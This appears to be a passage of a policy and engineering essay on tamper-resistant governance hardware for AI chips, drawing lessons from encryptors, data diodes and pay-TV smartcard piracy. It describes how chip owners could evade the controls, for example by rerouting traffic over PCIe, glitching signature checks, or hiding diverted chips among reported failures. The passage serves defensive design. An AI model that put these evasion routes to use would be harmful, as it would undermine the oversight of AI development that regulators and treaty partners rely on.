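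In the second year, one owner finds a training method that would bring large gains above the cap. Its rival agreed to the device to guard against this situation. A commitment is only credible if the device can withstand an owner who has changed its mind, so the enclosure has to be as strong as it would be for an owner who had objected from the start.

Consent still has some value, because willing owners may find and fix many flaws before anyone is tempted to exploit them. Encryptors have been installed and maintained carefully, and devices under such an agreement could be too, at least while both sides want it to last. But the encryptors' record against outsiders doesn't show what would happen after one side turned against the agreement.

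### The flexHEG threat models

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. Earlier work on computations between parties who don't trust one another had mostly assumed either that everyone would follow the protocol or that a cheater would not be deterred by the risk of being caught, and protection against the second kind of adversary was very slow. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, in which a party may cheat in any way it likes but would rather not be caught. The security of a protocol then depends on a deterrence factor, ε, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat.

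In a simple version of the method, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation. The other opens and checks one at random, then uses the remaining copy. If one copy has been doctored, the check catches it half the time, so ε, the probability of detection, is 1/2. If there are ten copies and nine are opened, ε rises to 9/10. Random inspection of chips works on a similar principle.

Petrie and Aarne apply the distinction between covert and overt adversaries to four uses of flexHEG.

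For domestic oversight, the adversary is a covert developer. It may have the chips in its own data centre or use them through a cloud company. If inspectors check for tampering at random, the developer has to hide the damage well or restrict it to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. It might prefer to exploit a software flaw or an ambiguity in the rule, because it could later call the result a mistake.

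When flexHEG is used to verify a treaty, the adversary is a state, which might have hundreds of specialists working to bypass the device. The state would still act in secret, because if it broke the treaty openly, the other parties would have nothing left to verify. Intelligence agencies and random inspections limit what it can do. Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware for this case, following the model of nuclear inspections.

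Treaty enforcement also has to account for an overt adversary. A state that has announced its withdrawal could openly put thousands of technical experts to work on the devices. Inspections and whistleblowers would no longer matter. The remaining obstacles would be practical, such as how many chips the state ruins for each one it unlocks, how much of the right equipment it has, and how long each chip takes to unlock.

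The last use is protecting model weights. The adversaries are outsiders or rogue employees, and the owner wants the device to work, so the encryptors' record is relevant here.

Across all four, Petrie and Aarne ask for a system secure enough that circumventing it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that deterred cheating without perfect verification, thanks to surprise inspections. This is a poor example because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while it was a party. The standard is still reasonable, and some arithmetic shows what it depends on.

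### What cheating costs

The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose an owner has to spend $20 million to find a way of disabling its operation counters, and then $2,000 on each chip it modifies. Each modified chip earns the owner an extra $10,000. The net gain per chip is $8,000, so for *n* chips the profit is:

profit = $8,000 × *n* − $20 million

The owner breaks even at 2,500 chips. A 10% chance of a $500 million penalty adds an expected cost of $50 million, so the owner has to recover $70 million and the break-even point rises to 8,750 chips. The break-even point stays at 2,500 for a state that no court can fine.

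The 10% would depend on the number of modified chips. If the owner has 100,000 chips and has altered 8,750, inspectors who examine 50 at random have about a 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Even if they recognised the damage on only one altered chip in twenty, they would catch the owner about 20% of the time. A rule that is profitable to break only on a large scale therefore suits inspectors with mediocre seals, provided they can enter the building.

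A fixed penalty is weak against owners with many chips. If discovery were certain, the owner would have to recover $520 million, which would take 65,000 modified chips. An owner with 100,000 could modify all of them, pay the fine and still make $280 million. The regulator would need a penalty that grows with the number of chips, or the power to shut them down before they have earned the money.

The calculation also changes if the first owner shares its method. A second owner who gets the method free doesn't have to recover the $20 million spent on research, so without a penalty, cheating is profitable from the first chip. A class break is so damaging because everyone with the same device can use a method that only one owner paid to develop.

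A thief who wants a secret has to open only one device. At the same prices, that would cost $20,002,000, and the thief would come out ahead if the model weights inside were worth more. Some conduct rules can be broken the same way because they depend on a shared secret. If one key signs the licences for every chip, an owner who steals it can license them all, so Petrie suggests splitting the power to sign among several parties and using different keys for different batches.

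### Six questions to ask of a precedent

The same considerations can be put to any older device that someone offers as a model for AI chips:

1. Who possesses it? A module in a bank's guarded computer room and an identical module in an opponent's workshop face different attacks. The answer should cover the device's whole life, including resale and theft.

2. Does it protect a secret or enforce a rule about conduct? One successful theft can be enough to defeat the protection of a secret. An owner breaking a conduct rule may have to alter thousands of devices before it pays, which gives inspectors more to find.

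3. Does one break spread? Petrie's blocks would force an attacker to repeat physical work thousands of times on each chip, but a flaw in their common logic would be present in all of them, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. A rule-setter that can replace the hardware often, as pay-TV operators have done with yearly changes of card, can at least limit how long a break is useful.

4. Does the rule-setter keep supplying something of value? A broadcaster sends new programmes every day, and a pirate has to keep finding a way to decode them. The owner of an AI chip already has the whole chip. An expiring licence imitates a continuing supply, but it's only permission, and an owner who has disabled the check never needs another.

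5. Is there an independent record? Electricity use could reveal that a data centre was running at full load when its counters showed little work, although Ansari notes that it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing without further evidence. The record also has to persuade outsiders. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in Aumann and Lindell's original scheme the honest party could detect cheating but couldn't prove it to anyone else. Later versions produce evidence that any third party can check, which a regulator would need in court and a state would need to convince its allies.

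6. Can penalties reach the owner? A company with offices and bank accounts in the regulator's country has a lot to lose. A smuggler may have nothing there to seize, and a state that has left a treaty may already have accepted the sanctions as the price of leaving.

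## Which lessons from encryptors, firewalls and diodes survive

Those six questions apply to a whole device, but a designer can also copy only some of the engineering in encryptors, firewalls and diodes. At least nine of their design lessons might be useful for AI chips. Each depends on something the owner provides, and an owner who wants the device to fail won't provide it. Where another arrangement can do the owner's part, the table lists it as a substitute.

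| Lesson | What it assumes about the owner | Verdict when the device constrains the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Every path passes through the monitor | Won't build another path | Survives with a substitute: seal the monitor in with the chip and encrypt what leaves |
| The mechanism is small enough to verify | Reports the flaws that testing missed | Survives, and matters more |
| Protected and unprotected sides are separate | Guards the protected side | Survives with a substitute: only the inside of the enclosure is protected |
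| Physics enforces the direction of flow | Won't lay a second cable | Fails |
| The operator can't read the keys | Loses if the keys leak | Survives with a substitute: keep secrets off the chip where possible |
| Tampering erases the keys | Has a secret to protect | Fails for limits on use, survives for attestation |
| The device fails closed | Accepts outages for its own safety | Survives, with a short grace period |
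| Staff keep inventory and custody records | Wants the records to be right | Survives with a substitute: outsiders count the chips and collect the dead ones |
| The maker patches devices in the field | Wants flaws fixed | Survives with a substitute: licences that expire |

### A monitor on every path

The idea of sending everything through one checkpoint goes back at least to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). James Anderson, who is not the Anderson of Anderson and Kuhn, wrote it with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The study describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

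1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every attempt goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An interlock in a secure enclosure is an attempt to meet the same conditions on an AI chip. The adversary also sounds similar. Computer security had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson worried about a "malicious user" who had permission to use it and could write programs. However, this user could reach the computer only through a terminal, while the Air Force kept the machine itself. The study says the concept depends on adequate physical security and protected communication lines, which it leaves to existing methods.

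The owner of an AI chip controls the room it sits in and can build a path that avoids the monitor. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a rule restricts the direct links between chips, the owner could send the data over PCIe, the chip's connection to its server, and have the server's main processor pass it on. On an H100, this would take about seven times as long as sending the same data over NVLink, the direct link. O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing PCIe down further as a deterrent.

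Some training methods need much less traffic. Two supposedly separate clusters could each train a copy of the same model on different data and exchange only the averaged adjustments that each copy needs. A few tampered chips could carry these adjustments between the clusters. A cap on cluster size is therefore easier to defeat than a cap on operations, which might require tampering with thousands of chips.

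If the owner can't be relied on to cooperate, a designer can seal the monitor in with the chip, so that every wire leaving the enclosure has already passed through the monitor, and encrypt the traffic. In the cluster startup process that Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then finds the public keys of its chip's partners, either by asking an outside authority for approval or by looking them up in a local table. It generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends it to each partner, encrypted so that only that partner can read it. The owner can still lay a second cable to an unapproved chip, but that chip won't be able to decrypt the data it receives.

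This works only if the interlock covers every way in or out. An interlock on the network card of an NVL72 rack would leave the NVLink connections open. Anderson warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure if its designers add security later, but he was writing about operating systems full of flaws that a user could exploit from within. An interlock that covers every connection has a better chance as a later addition because it can treat the chip as a black box.

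Even monitors on every path can miss a violation spread across several permitted actions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns of composition attacks, which extract data by combining individually authorised operations, and finds that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. For training caps, the operation logs that interlocks pass from chip to chip partly address this problem, because they add up work that looks harmless on each chip alone.

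### Small enough to check

Anderson illustrated the size condition with GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. It and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to check completely. The Air Force could hire "tiger teams" to try to break in. No known team had failed at the time, but a failure would have shown only that the team had found no way in.

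The lesson that depends least on the owner's cooperation is to keep the device small. Owners may not report flaws that favour them, so the designers have to find more of the flaws before shipping the device, which is easier if it is small. Owners will also want to audit the device for hidden surveillance, and a small device is easier to audit.

But the tasks proposed for the guarantee processor would make it larger. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. They also want it to manage encryption, keep accurate time, store months of logs and install updates. Even on the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, a 192nd share would be more than 400 million. Much of that would be repeated arithmetic circuitry, which is easier to check than the same number of transistors in varied logic, but the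 processor would still be far too complex for a few people to understand completely.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help engineers plan security tests and write the formal properties that a design must satisfy. It also reports that verification still depends on labour-intensive methods, and that flaws introduced before manufacture can reach deployed chips unnoticed. To rely less on any one check, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, giving all three the same instructions and acting on the result that at least two of them produce. This protects against a flaw or backdoor in one product, but not against a mistake in the rule all three run.

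Even a perfect check of the design doesn't show whether the device in the rack matches it. Someone also has to pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design.

### A smaller protected side

An encryptor has a readable side and an encrypted side, and its owner keeps the readable side in a guarded building. The owner of an AI chip is on both sides of the interlock, because it supplies the training data and collects the finished model. The rule-setter can't treat the owner's building as protected, so only the inside of the enclosure counts as the protected side. Existing chips don't have such a clean boundary. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, which the owner also holds.

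The boundary determines how much traffic the interlock has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, using a common method called AES-GCM. The encryption takes about 50 operations per byte and the check that nobody has altered the data takes about half as many again, so they use 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second. The share of its computing power that encryption would need is:

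share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 × 10⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| NVLink, chip to chip | 900 × 10⁹ | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹² | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |

(The formula printed in their report for PCIe repeats the memory figure, but their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.)

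These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the chip wouldn't necessarily lose that much speed, because separate circuits could do the encryption. The percentages would then be a rough guide to the extra power and board space needed. The delay could be small, because the circuits can prepare most of the cipher before the data arrives. But a modern network card encrypts about 100 gigabytes a second, so covering an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of nine such cards.

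Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there were high-level political support. If the two kinds of percentage are roughly comparable, a regulator could ask for encrypted chip-to-chip links, but encrypted memory would probably require something like a treaty. The simplest way to avoid having to encrypt memory is to put it inside the enclosure. Enclosing a whole rack would also remove the need to encrypt the links between its 72 chips. But an owner who broke into the enclosure would gain access to all 72, and technicians would have to break the seal to replace a failed chip.

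Another option, which takes much less computation, is to authenticate only a random sample of the traffic. The sending and receiving devices share a secret list of which blocks of data will have real signatures, and the rest get fake ones that look the same. The receiver then checks some of the real ones. If it checks one block in a hundred, an owner who alters 300 blocks has about a 5% chance of escaping notice. Sampling can therefore catch an owner who falsifies a log in transit. But it can't control which chips work together, because the data is no longer secret and an unapproved chip at the end of a second cable could read it.

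Encryption cannot keep a finished model inside the cluster, because the chips are useless to a developer who can't get a readable model out. Messages between two military bases, by comparison, can stay encrypted the whole way between friendly buildings. When the model leaves the cluster, the most an interlock can do is attach a signed record of the operations that went into it.

### One-way links

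A data diode is the most reliable of the three older devices, but its reliability does the least to restrain an owner. Suppose a treaty allows a data centre to receive training data but forbids it to send trained models abroad, and inspectors install a diode that only lets data in. The diode blocks outbound data only on its own fibre, so the owner could lay an ordinary cable beside it, or a technician could carry the model out on a drive. Much of a diode's protection at a power station depends on the engineers, who avoid second cables because they don't want intruders in the turbine controls.

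Moving the diode inside the enclosure doesn't solve the problem. If the diode is the chip's only connection, the chip can't return results and is useless. If the chip returns its results over another connection, that connection needs an interlock, and the diode adds little.

A diode can still protect the owner from the rule-setter, by letting licences into a site with no internet connection and letting nothing out. The owner has every reason to install such a diode properly. However, it wouldn't work with Petrie's main off-switch design, because the chip has to send out random numbers before it can get a licence. Each request sends out about 10 kilobytes, which Petrie concedes may worry the owner of an isolated data centre. He also describes a variant in which each block combines its own identity with a count of the licences it has used. An authoriser who knew both could work out the next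 request without receiving anything from the chip, so this variant might work behind a diode.

### Keys the operator can't read

Military encryptors and bank security modules hold keys that their operators don't need to see. Keeping the keys hidden protects the owner from spies and dishonest employees, so the owner doesn't hire a laboratory to extract them, even if it might occasionally resent the procedures.

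The owner of an AI chip might try to extract a secret key from it, so Petrie's blocks hold only a public key. The manufacturer builds this key into the circuit, because wiring is harder to change than a key written into memory after manufacture. The authoriser keeps the matching private key. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the private key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

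Attestation can't avoid secrets so easily, since a chip needs a private key to sign statements about itself. Giving every chip a different key at least limits the damage from one theft. The encryption scheme for clusters limits the damage less, because each chip saves work by using a single key for all its partners. An owner who breaks into one chip can therefore read what its partners send and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign messages with their own private keys, which their partners don't have, to expose the forgeries.

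Owners may be able to get around a secret key without opening the device that holds it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes HPNN, a method of locking an AI model so that it works properly only on a device with a secret key. Researchers later recovered information about the key from the locked model's structure, weights and answers to queries, without reading the key from the device. Locking a model is a different problem from licensing a chip, but the attack shows how a secret can leak through the behaviour it controls.

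### Erasing keys and disabling the chip

An AI chip can still compute after it has erased its keys, so whether erasure is enough depends on what the rule protects.

Erasure may be enough to protect model weights, provided that it happens before the thief copies them. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that cancelling a device's keys can't recall weights that have already left it. For attestation, erasure is enough as long as someone notices, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that every chip regularly report that all is well and that inspectors investigate any chip that stops reporting.

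Erasure fails when the rule limits how much the chip may compute, because the owner loses only the ability to prove things that it no longer wants to prove. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to disable the chip instead, which differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse:

- Erase a key that the chip needs to start up. Some commercial security modules already erase keys in this way, but an attacker with an unprotected copy of the start-up software might revive the chip.
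- Erase the settings that tune the chip's electrical connections. The manufacturer could restore them after a false alarm. So could an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure.
- Blow fuses or send a surge through the circuits, which does permanent damage.
- Ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder, on the chip's surface. A small electrical pulse would set it off and the heat would destroy the circuits.

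The tamper responses that best resist a state also do the most damage in a false alarm. If a faulty sensor makes an encryptor erase its keys, the staff can load new ones. If it burns out an AI chip, the owner has to replace the chip. Suppose that each chip's enclosure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year. An owner with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose about 100 of them a year, or $3 million. A large developer could absorb that cost, but it would also lose whatever those chips were computing. It would then have a good argument for less sensitive sensors, which would also make it easier for an owner to cut into the enclosure undetected.

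The response also has to be fast. Petrie and Aarne say that deriving a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure might take seconds, while some attacks have to be stopped within milliseconds. They recommend pairing such keys with active sensors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both anti-tamper hardware and the enforcement of limits on computing as unsolved problems. The older devices offer plenty of experience with sensors but much less with what should happen after a sensor detects tampering.

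### Thousands of off-switches

Another way to stop an owner from removing the security hardware is to spread it across the chip. A single guarantee processor is easier to harden physically, as Ansari notes, but it is also a single point of failure. Petrie's design would instead use thousands of security blocks. Each would also do a small job the chip needs, so carelessly removing one would cause errors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving their useful functions intact.

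This might work even against a rich attacker. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to alter 5,001 of them with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire circuits. If each alteration takes ten minutes and succeeds 99.9% of the time, one chip takes about five weeks, and the chance that every alteration succeeds is about 0.7%. The attacker would ruin roughly 150 chips for each one unlocked. The real success rate is likely to be lower. Petrie expects the features on the newest chips to be too fine for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve, and wants designers to place the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work.

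Spreading security blocks across the chip makes it harder to audit. An owner might rewrite its software to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. To rule this out, auditors would have to check the layout of the entire chip, which is among the manufacturer's most valuable secrets, and confirm that every route for calculation or data crosses several blocks. Each block has under 40,000 transistors and so meets Anderson's third condition, but the arrangement of all 10,000 blocks does not. With a guarantee processor, auditors can study one component, whose design the maker could publish, and treat the rest of the chip as a black box.

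The mixture of designs that Petrie recommends makes the audit longer. One kind of block would use a shared secret key instead of public-key cryptography, which quantum computers may be able to break. Another would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence would have to contain 50 of these bits, chosen at random by the block. With about 100 licences over five years, an owner who kept every old licence would have learned at most half the bits. The owner would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request, which could take up to 2²⁵ attempts. With a one-second delay for each attempt, that is about a year of guessing for one month's licence. The design is ingenious, but auditors would have to approve it as well, and the authoriser would have to protect a large store of secrets.

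The blocks also show less than a guarantee processor. In their basic form, they show whether a chip has permission to run, but not what it ran or how much work went into a particular model. They can't go into existing chips, they would complicate the layout of new ones, and a design flaw could stop a paying customer's chips from working. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a treaty that has to survive a state's open withdrawal, but a domestic regulator who can send inspectors would do better with one component that everyone can examine.

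### Failing closed

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should grant access only when a rule permits it. A firewall configured this way drops any packet that matches no rule. The company accepts the occasional lost message to keep intruders out.

When a device is compulsory, the owner bears the harm from every mistaken refusal, while the rule-setter gets most of the benefit. Making chips stop without a licence still works, because the owner then has to keep the licensing system running to use them.

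Even rare false stops add up across thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware. If Meta had added a guarantee device to each chip, and each device had wrongly stopped its chip only once in ten years, the devices would have caused more than four additional stops a day.

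Some of the chips will also be doing work that people depend on. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* warns that cutting off a healthy drone or a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, and that designers should decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing. For AI chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring licences in on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne discuss a basic set of rules under which a chip could always run at reduced speed.

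Each concession also helps an owner who wants to cheat. If licences last a week, a state that leaves a treaty can use its chips without restriction for up to a week. If chips can always run at a quarter of their normal speed, an owner with 40,000 of them has the equivalent of 10,000 unrestricted chips. A regulator can accept a grace period of days when the forbidden training run would take months, but it should be much more reluctant to accept a permanent fallback speed.

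### Records kept by the owner

Anderson found that guarding the encryption equipment for terminals handling classified work could cost many times more than the equipment itself, and recommended developing a cheaper secure terminal. The Air Force paid for the guards because it wanted to protect its secrets. The owner of AI chips also has good reason to guard and count them, since they are expensive and easy to sell, but it has no reason to share an honest count with a regulator.

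Frequent hardware faults make it easier for a dishonest owner to hide the diversion of working chips. Suppose 5,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips fail in a year. The owner could report 5,200 failures and move 200 working chips to another building, where technicians would have time to open the enclosures. It could also report other chips as lost in transit or damaged by a coolant leak. A military unit that loses an encryptor wants its superiors to know, because an enemy may have it, whereas a dishonest chip owner reports a loss to hide the fact that it still has the chips.

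How much missing chips matter depends on the rule. Even at the H100's full 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 200 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator who cares only about runs of that size can tolerate some missing chips. But if the rule instead limits how many chips can work together, a few of those 200 could secretly connect two large clusters. The owner could use the others to practice opening an enclosure without leaving marks.

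The substitute is a record that the owner doesn't control. The manufacturer knows which chips it sold, and inspectors can compare its list with the chips still reporting. The owner should have to hand over every dead chip before it gets a replacement, and pay a large deposit for any it can't produce. The rules also need to allow for honest repairs. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips and network equipment fail often enough for operators to swap them regularly, which complicates a scheme that approves only a fixed set of chips. If outside workshops do the repairs under licence, they become a weak point too.

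### Patches that the owner doesn't want

A sensible company installs the security patches that its firewall's maker releases. The owner of a constrained chip will install a patch that stops false alarms, but not one that closes a loophole it has been using. Licences that expire and require a minimum software version deal with an owner's refusal to update. The device also has to reject old software, or the owner could reinstall the version with the loophole. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, a standard feature in which secure memory holds a version number and the device won't start any older software.

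An owner with physical access has other ways to resist. A well-timed disturbance to the chip's power supply can make it skip a signature check and accept software from anyone. Designers can guard against this by repeating the check and comparing the results. If a device measures a licence's life in chip cycles, the owner can also leave the chip idle and use the saved allowance after new rules arrive. A trustworthy clock would prevent this, and so might compulsory reports of how much the owner uses each chip.

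Some parts can't be patched. Petrie and Aarne's basic set of rules can reassure owners only if no later update can revoke it, so any security hole in it stays open unless the owner agrees to a repair. Petrie's blocks have their public keys and logic fixed in the circuit, so a malicious update can't change them, but a useful one can't either. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years. An owner who discovered a flaw in the first month could exploit it for almost all of that time, and the only remedy would be a new generation of chips.

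## Pay-TV conditional access: a device in the home of the person it restricts

Pay-TV operators put the security functions on a plastic card that cost a few dollars. When pirates copied the card, operators posted their customers a new one, which was cheaper than a new generation of chips.

The card belonged to a conditional access system, which a pay-TV operator uses to let only paying subscribers decode its signal. A satellite broadcast reaches every dish in its coverage area, including those of people who haven't paid and people in countries where the operator has no rights to the film. The restriction therefore has to work inside the home. The inversion is clear here because the viewer controls the room where the device sits and would get every channel free if its security failed. An abstract in the University of Cambridge Security Group's *1997 seminars* (1997) describes the smartcard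 versions as the first large-scale consumer use of both cryptography and tamper-resistant processors.

### From the satellite to the screen

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), sets out the typical design of the 1990s. (Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn are the Anderson and Kuhn who described the bank security module.) Take a subscriber watching a film on BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster that used a system called VideoCrypt:

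1. The broadcaster scrambles the picture by cutting each line at some point and swapping the two halves. A short-lived key, the control word, determines where the cuts fall.
2. It transmits the scrambled picture together with entitlement messages. Some of these tell a particular card what its subscriber has paid for, or order it to stop working. Others contain numbers from which a card can calculate the next control word.
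3. The set-top box passes the messages to the subscriber's smartcard, which has its own small processor and memory.
4. If the subscriber may watch the film, the card combines the numbers with a secret master key and gives the box the resulting control word.
5. The box puts the halves of each line back in place, and soon needs another control word.

The calculation in the card is:

control word = MAC(*K*; *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃, *m*₄)

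Here *K* is the master key and the *m*s are messages from the broadcast. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* reports that a VideoCrypt card produced a new 60-bit control word every 2.5 seconds.

The box did the computationally intensive descrambling with a custom chip that could stay in use for years. The card handled the keys, which the operator expected attackers to obtain. If every successful attack had forced the operator to replace the box as well as the card, the business would have been much less attractive.

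The broadcast had room for only about ten entitlement messages a second, so sending one permission to each of five million subscribers would have taken almost six days. Operators mostly sent orders to stop instead. A card kept working until it received one, which in firewall terms means the system failed open. Some viewers cancelled their subscriptions and used equipment that kept the order from reaching the card.

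### One secret in every card

BSkyB scrambled each programme once for everybody, so every card that could unlock it had to produce the same control word. A simple way to do this was to give all the cards the same master key. A pirate who extracted the key from one card could then make working copies for anyone without opening another, which is known as a class break. Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* reports that Canadian dealers could pool about $50,000 to have a programmer crack the latest American card, and that pirate cards sold for about $200. Ignoring other costs, the dealers would have broken even after about 250 sales.

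Some attacks did not require opening a card. Someone who bought a second-hand PC recovered the deleted files on its disk and found one operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a card and ignored deactivation commands.

SIM cards contained similar chips but had a better record, because each held the secret of only one account. Anderson draws this contrast in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* and describes how shared secrets hurt BSkyB in the 1990s. BSkyB changed its cards about once a year, and its technology supplier's research department grew from 60 to 200 people in four years. At the trial of a card forger, BSkyB put its losses at £30 million. According to *Copyright and DRM*, pirate cards were costing the broadcaster 5% of its revenue by mid-1995.

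The £30 million is the victim's own estimate. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* fairly objects to such estimates because people who watch for free might never have paid. But the supplier's 140 extra researchers were a real expense, and after four years of this growth in staff, the pirates were still keeping up.

### What operators did between cards

Pirates usually had copies of a new BSkyB card on sale within months. If copying took them three months, they could sell copies for the nine months left before the next yearly change. Changing cards more often would have cost too much, since each card cost several dollars and most subscribers paid less than $20 a month.

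Operators therefore looked for ways to disable the copies while leaving the genuine cards in place. They broadcast small programs that gave one result on a genuine card and another on an imitation, which then produced the wrong control words. *Copyright and DRM* counts this among their more effective tricks, but Kuhn says such surprises worked for only a few days. He wanted operators to plan for replacing keys and cards when they first designed the system, and to assume that pirates would take apart any security chip within weeks if they could make a million dollars from it.

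Operators also had to decide when to disable a pirate's cards. If an operator disabled a new pirate's cards immediately, rival pirates took over the customers. If it waited until one pirate had driven the others out of business, it could cut off far more viewers at once and ruin that pirate's reputation. But waiting too long gave the pirate the money to become a lasting problem. A regulator that discovered how chip owners were cheating might also want to watch for a while before acting. Waiting could do more permanent harm than it did in pay-TV, however, because a month of forbidden training can produce a model that the owner keeps.

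Manufacturers later made the cards harder to copy by building secret algorithms into the circuits, so a pirate had to trace thousands of logic gates instead of reading out a memory. Only a handful of laboratories could do that, and the industry hired many of them as consultants and watched the rest. One North American system, used in tens of millions of set-top boxes, was still secure after more than 15 years, according to *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, the abstract of a 2016 Chaos Computer Club talk. The person who broke it worked alone and used low-cost techniques, so the system may have lasted partly because few people had seriously tried to break it.

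### Changing keys without changing cards

A better arrangement of keys can limit the damage from an opened card. The Eurocrypt system gave each card its own key and a series of keys shared with larger and larger groups of cards. If one card's key turned up in pirate copies, the operator chose a new master key and encrypted it for every group that didn't include that card. The first message reached half the subscribers, the next reached half of those remaining, and so on. Ten million cards need 24 levels of groups, because 2²⁴ is about 17 million. The whole change takes fewer than fifty messages, including those that replace the compromised group keys.

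Kuhn proposed a pool of 300 keys, arranged in ten rows of 30. Each card holds ten keys, one from each row. When pirates open a card, they learn its ten keys. The operator stops using those keys and sends the next master key encrypted under each of the others. An honest subscriber's card can still decrypt the master key as long as it holds at least one key that pirates haven't learned.

Suppose pirates open 20 cards. The chance that none of the 20 held a particular key is (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%, so pirates have any given key with a probability of 49%. An honest card needs replacing only if they have all ten of its keys:

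share to replace = (1 − (29/30)²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08%

For an operator with five million subscribers, that is about 4,200 cards. About 150 of the 300 keys would still be safe, so the operator could send out the new master key in about 15 seconds at ten messages a second.

The protection weakens quickly as pirates open more cards. By the same formula, the operator would have to replace 13% of honest cards after pirates had opened 50, and 71% after they had opened 100. The operator also has to know which keys to retire. It could find out by buying pirate cards and examining them, since pirates need to advertise. A developer with 100,000 AI chips could afford to open 100 and would have no reason to reveal the keys. Kuhn's pool would therefore work much better against a few thieves than against the chips' owner.

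For licensing, chip designers can avoid the problem by storing only a public key on the chip. In the variants of Petrie's off-switch that store secrets, each block has its own, so opening one block doesn't unlock many others.

### DirecTV's countermeasure of January 2001

The most famous attack on pirate cards came from DirecTV, the largest American satellite broadcaster. Receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999 came with its H card, and DirecTV could update the software on both by satellite. Pirates reprogrammed genuine H cards to unlock every channel. DirecTV broadcast software that searched for altered cards and damaged them, and pirates responded by blocking changes to their cards.

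The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* gives the fullest account of what followed, based largely on sources among the pirates. DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and told the receivers to reject any card that lacked them, so pirates had to accept the data to keep watching. Over the following months DirecTV made 63 such updates, the last in November 2000. By then the pirates had worked out that the pieces formed a program that could permanently disable their cards. On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command to use it. Wired describes a faster build-up, with about five dozen pieces over two months.

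Nobody has a reliable count of the cards that failed. DirecTV gave no number, but its spokesman called the operation "by far our most successful effort" in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*.

| Source | Estimate of the damage |
|---|---|
| The Register | Thousands of altered H cards in the United States |
| Wired | Tens of thousands of cards |
| Slashdot | 100,000 cards |
| Sound & Vision | More than 200,000 non-paying users, most of them in Canada |

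The gap is partly because The Register's figure covers only the United States. The 100,000 figure comes from an account on Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*, written within days of the event, which attributes it only to "some". Estimates of the share of pirate cards affected also vary, from 75–80% on a pirate website to 98% in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*.

Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found that dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, and that pirates who used a PC to imitate a card had apparently escaped the attack altogether. The attack gave DirecTV some relief, but the company still had to pay for new cards. In 2002 it began mailing more than 15 million of them, its fourth generation since 1994, and planned to switch off the old signal afterwards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports a cost of "several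 tens of millions of dollars", with each card costing less than $10.

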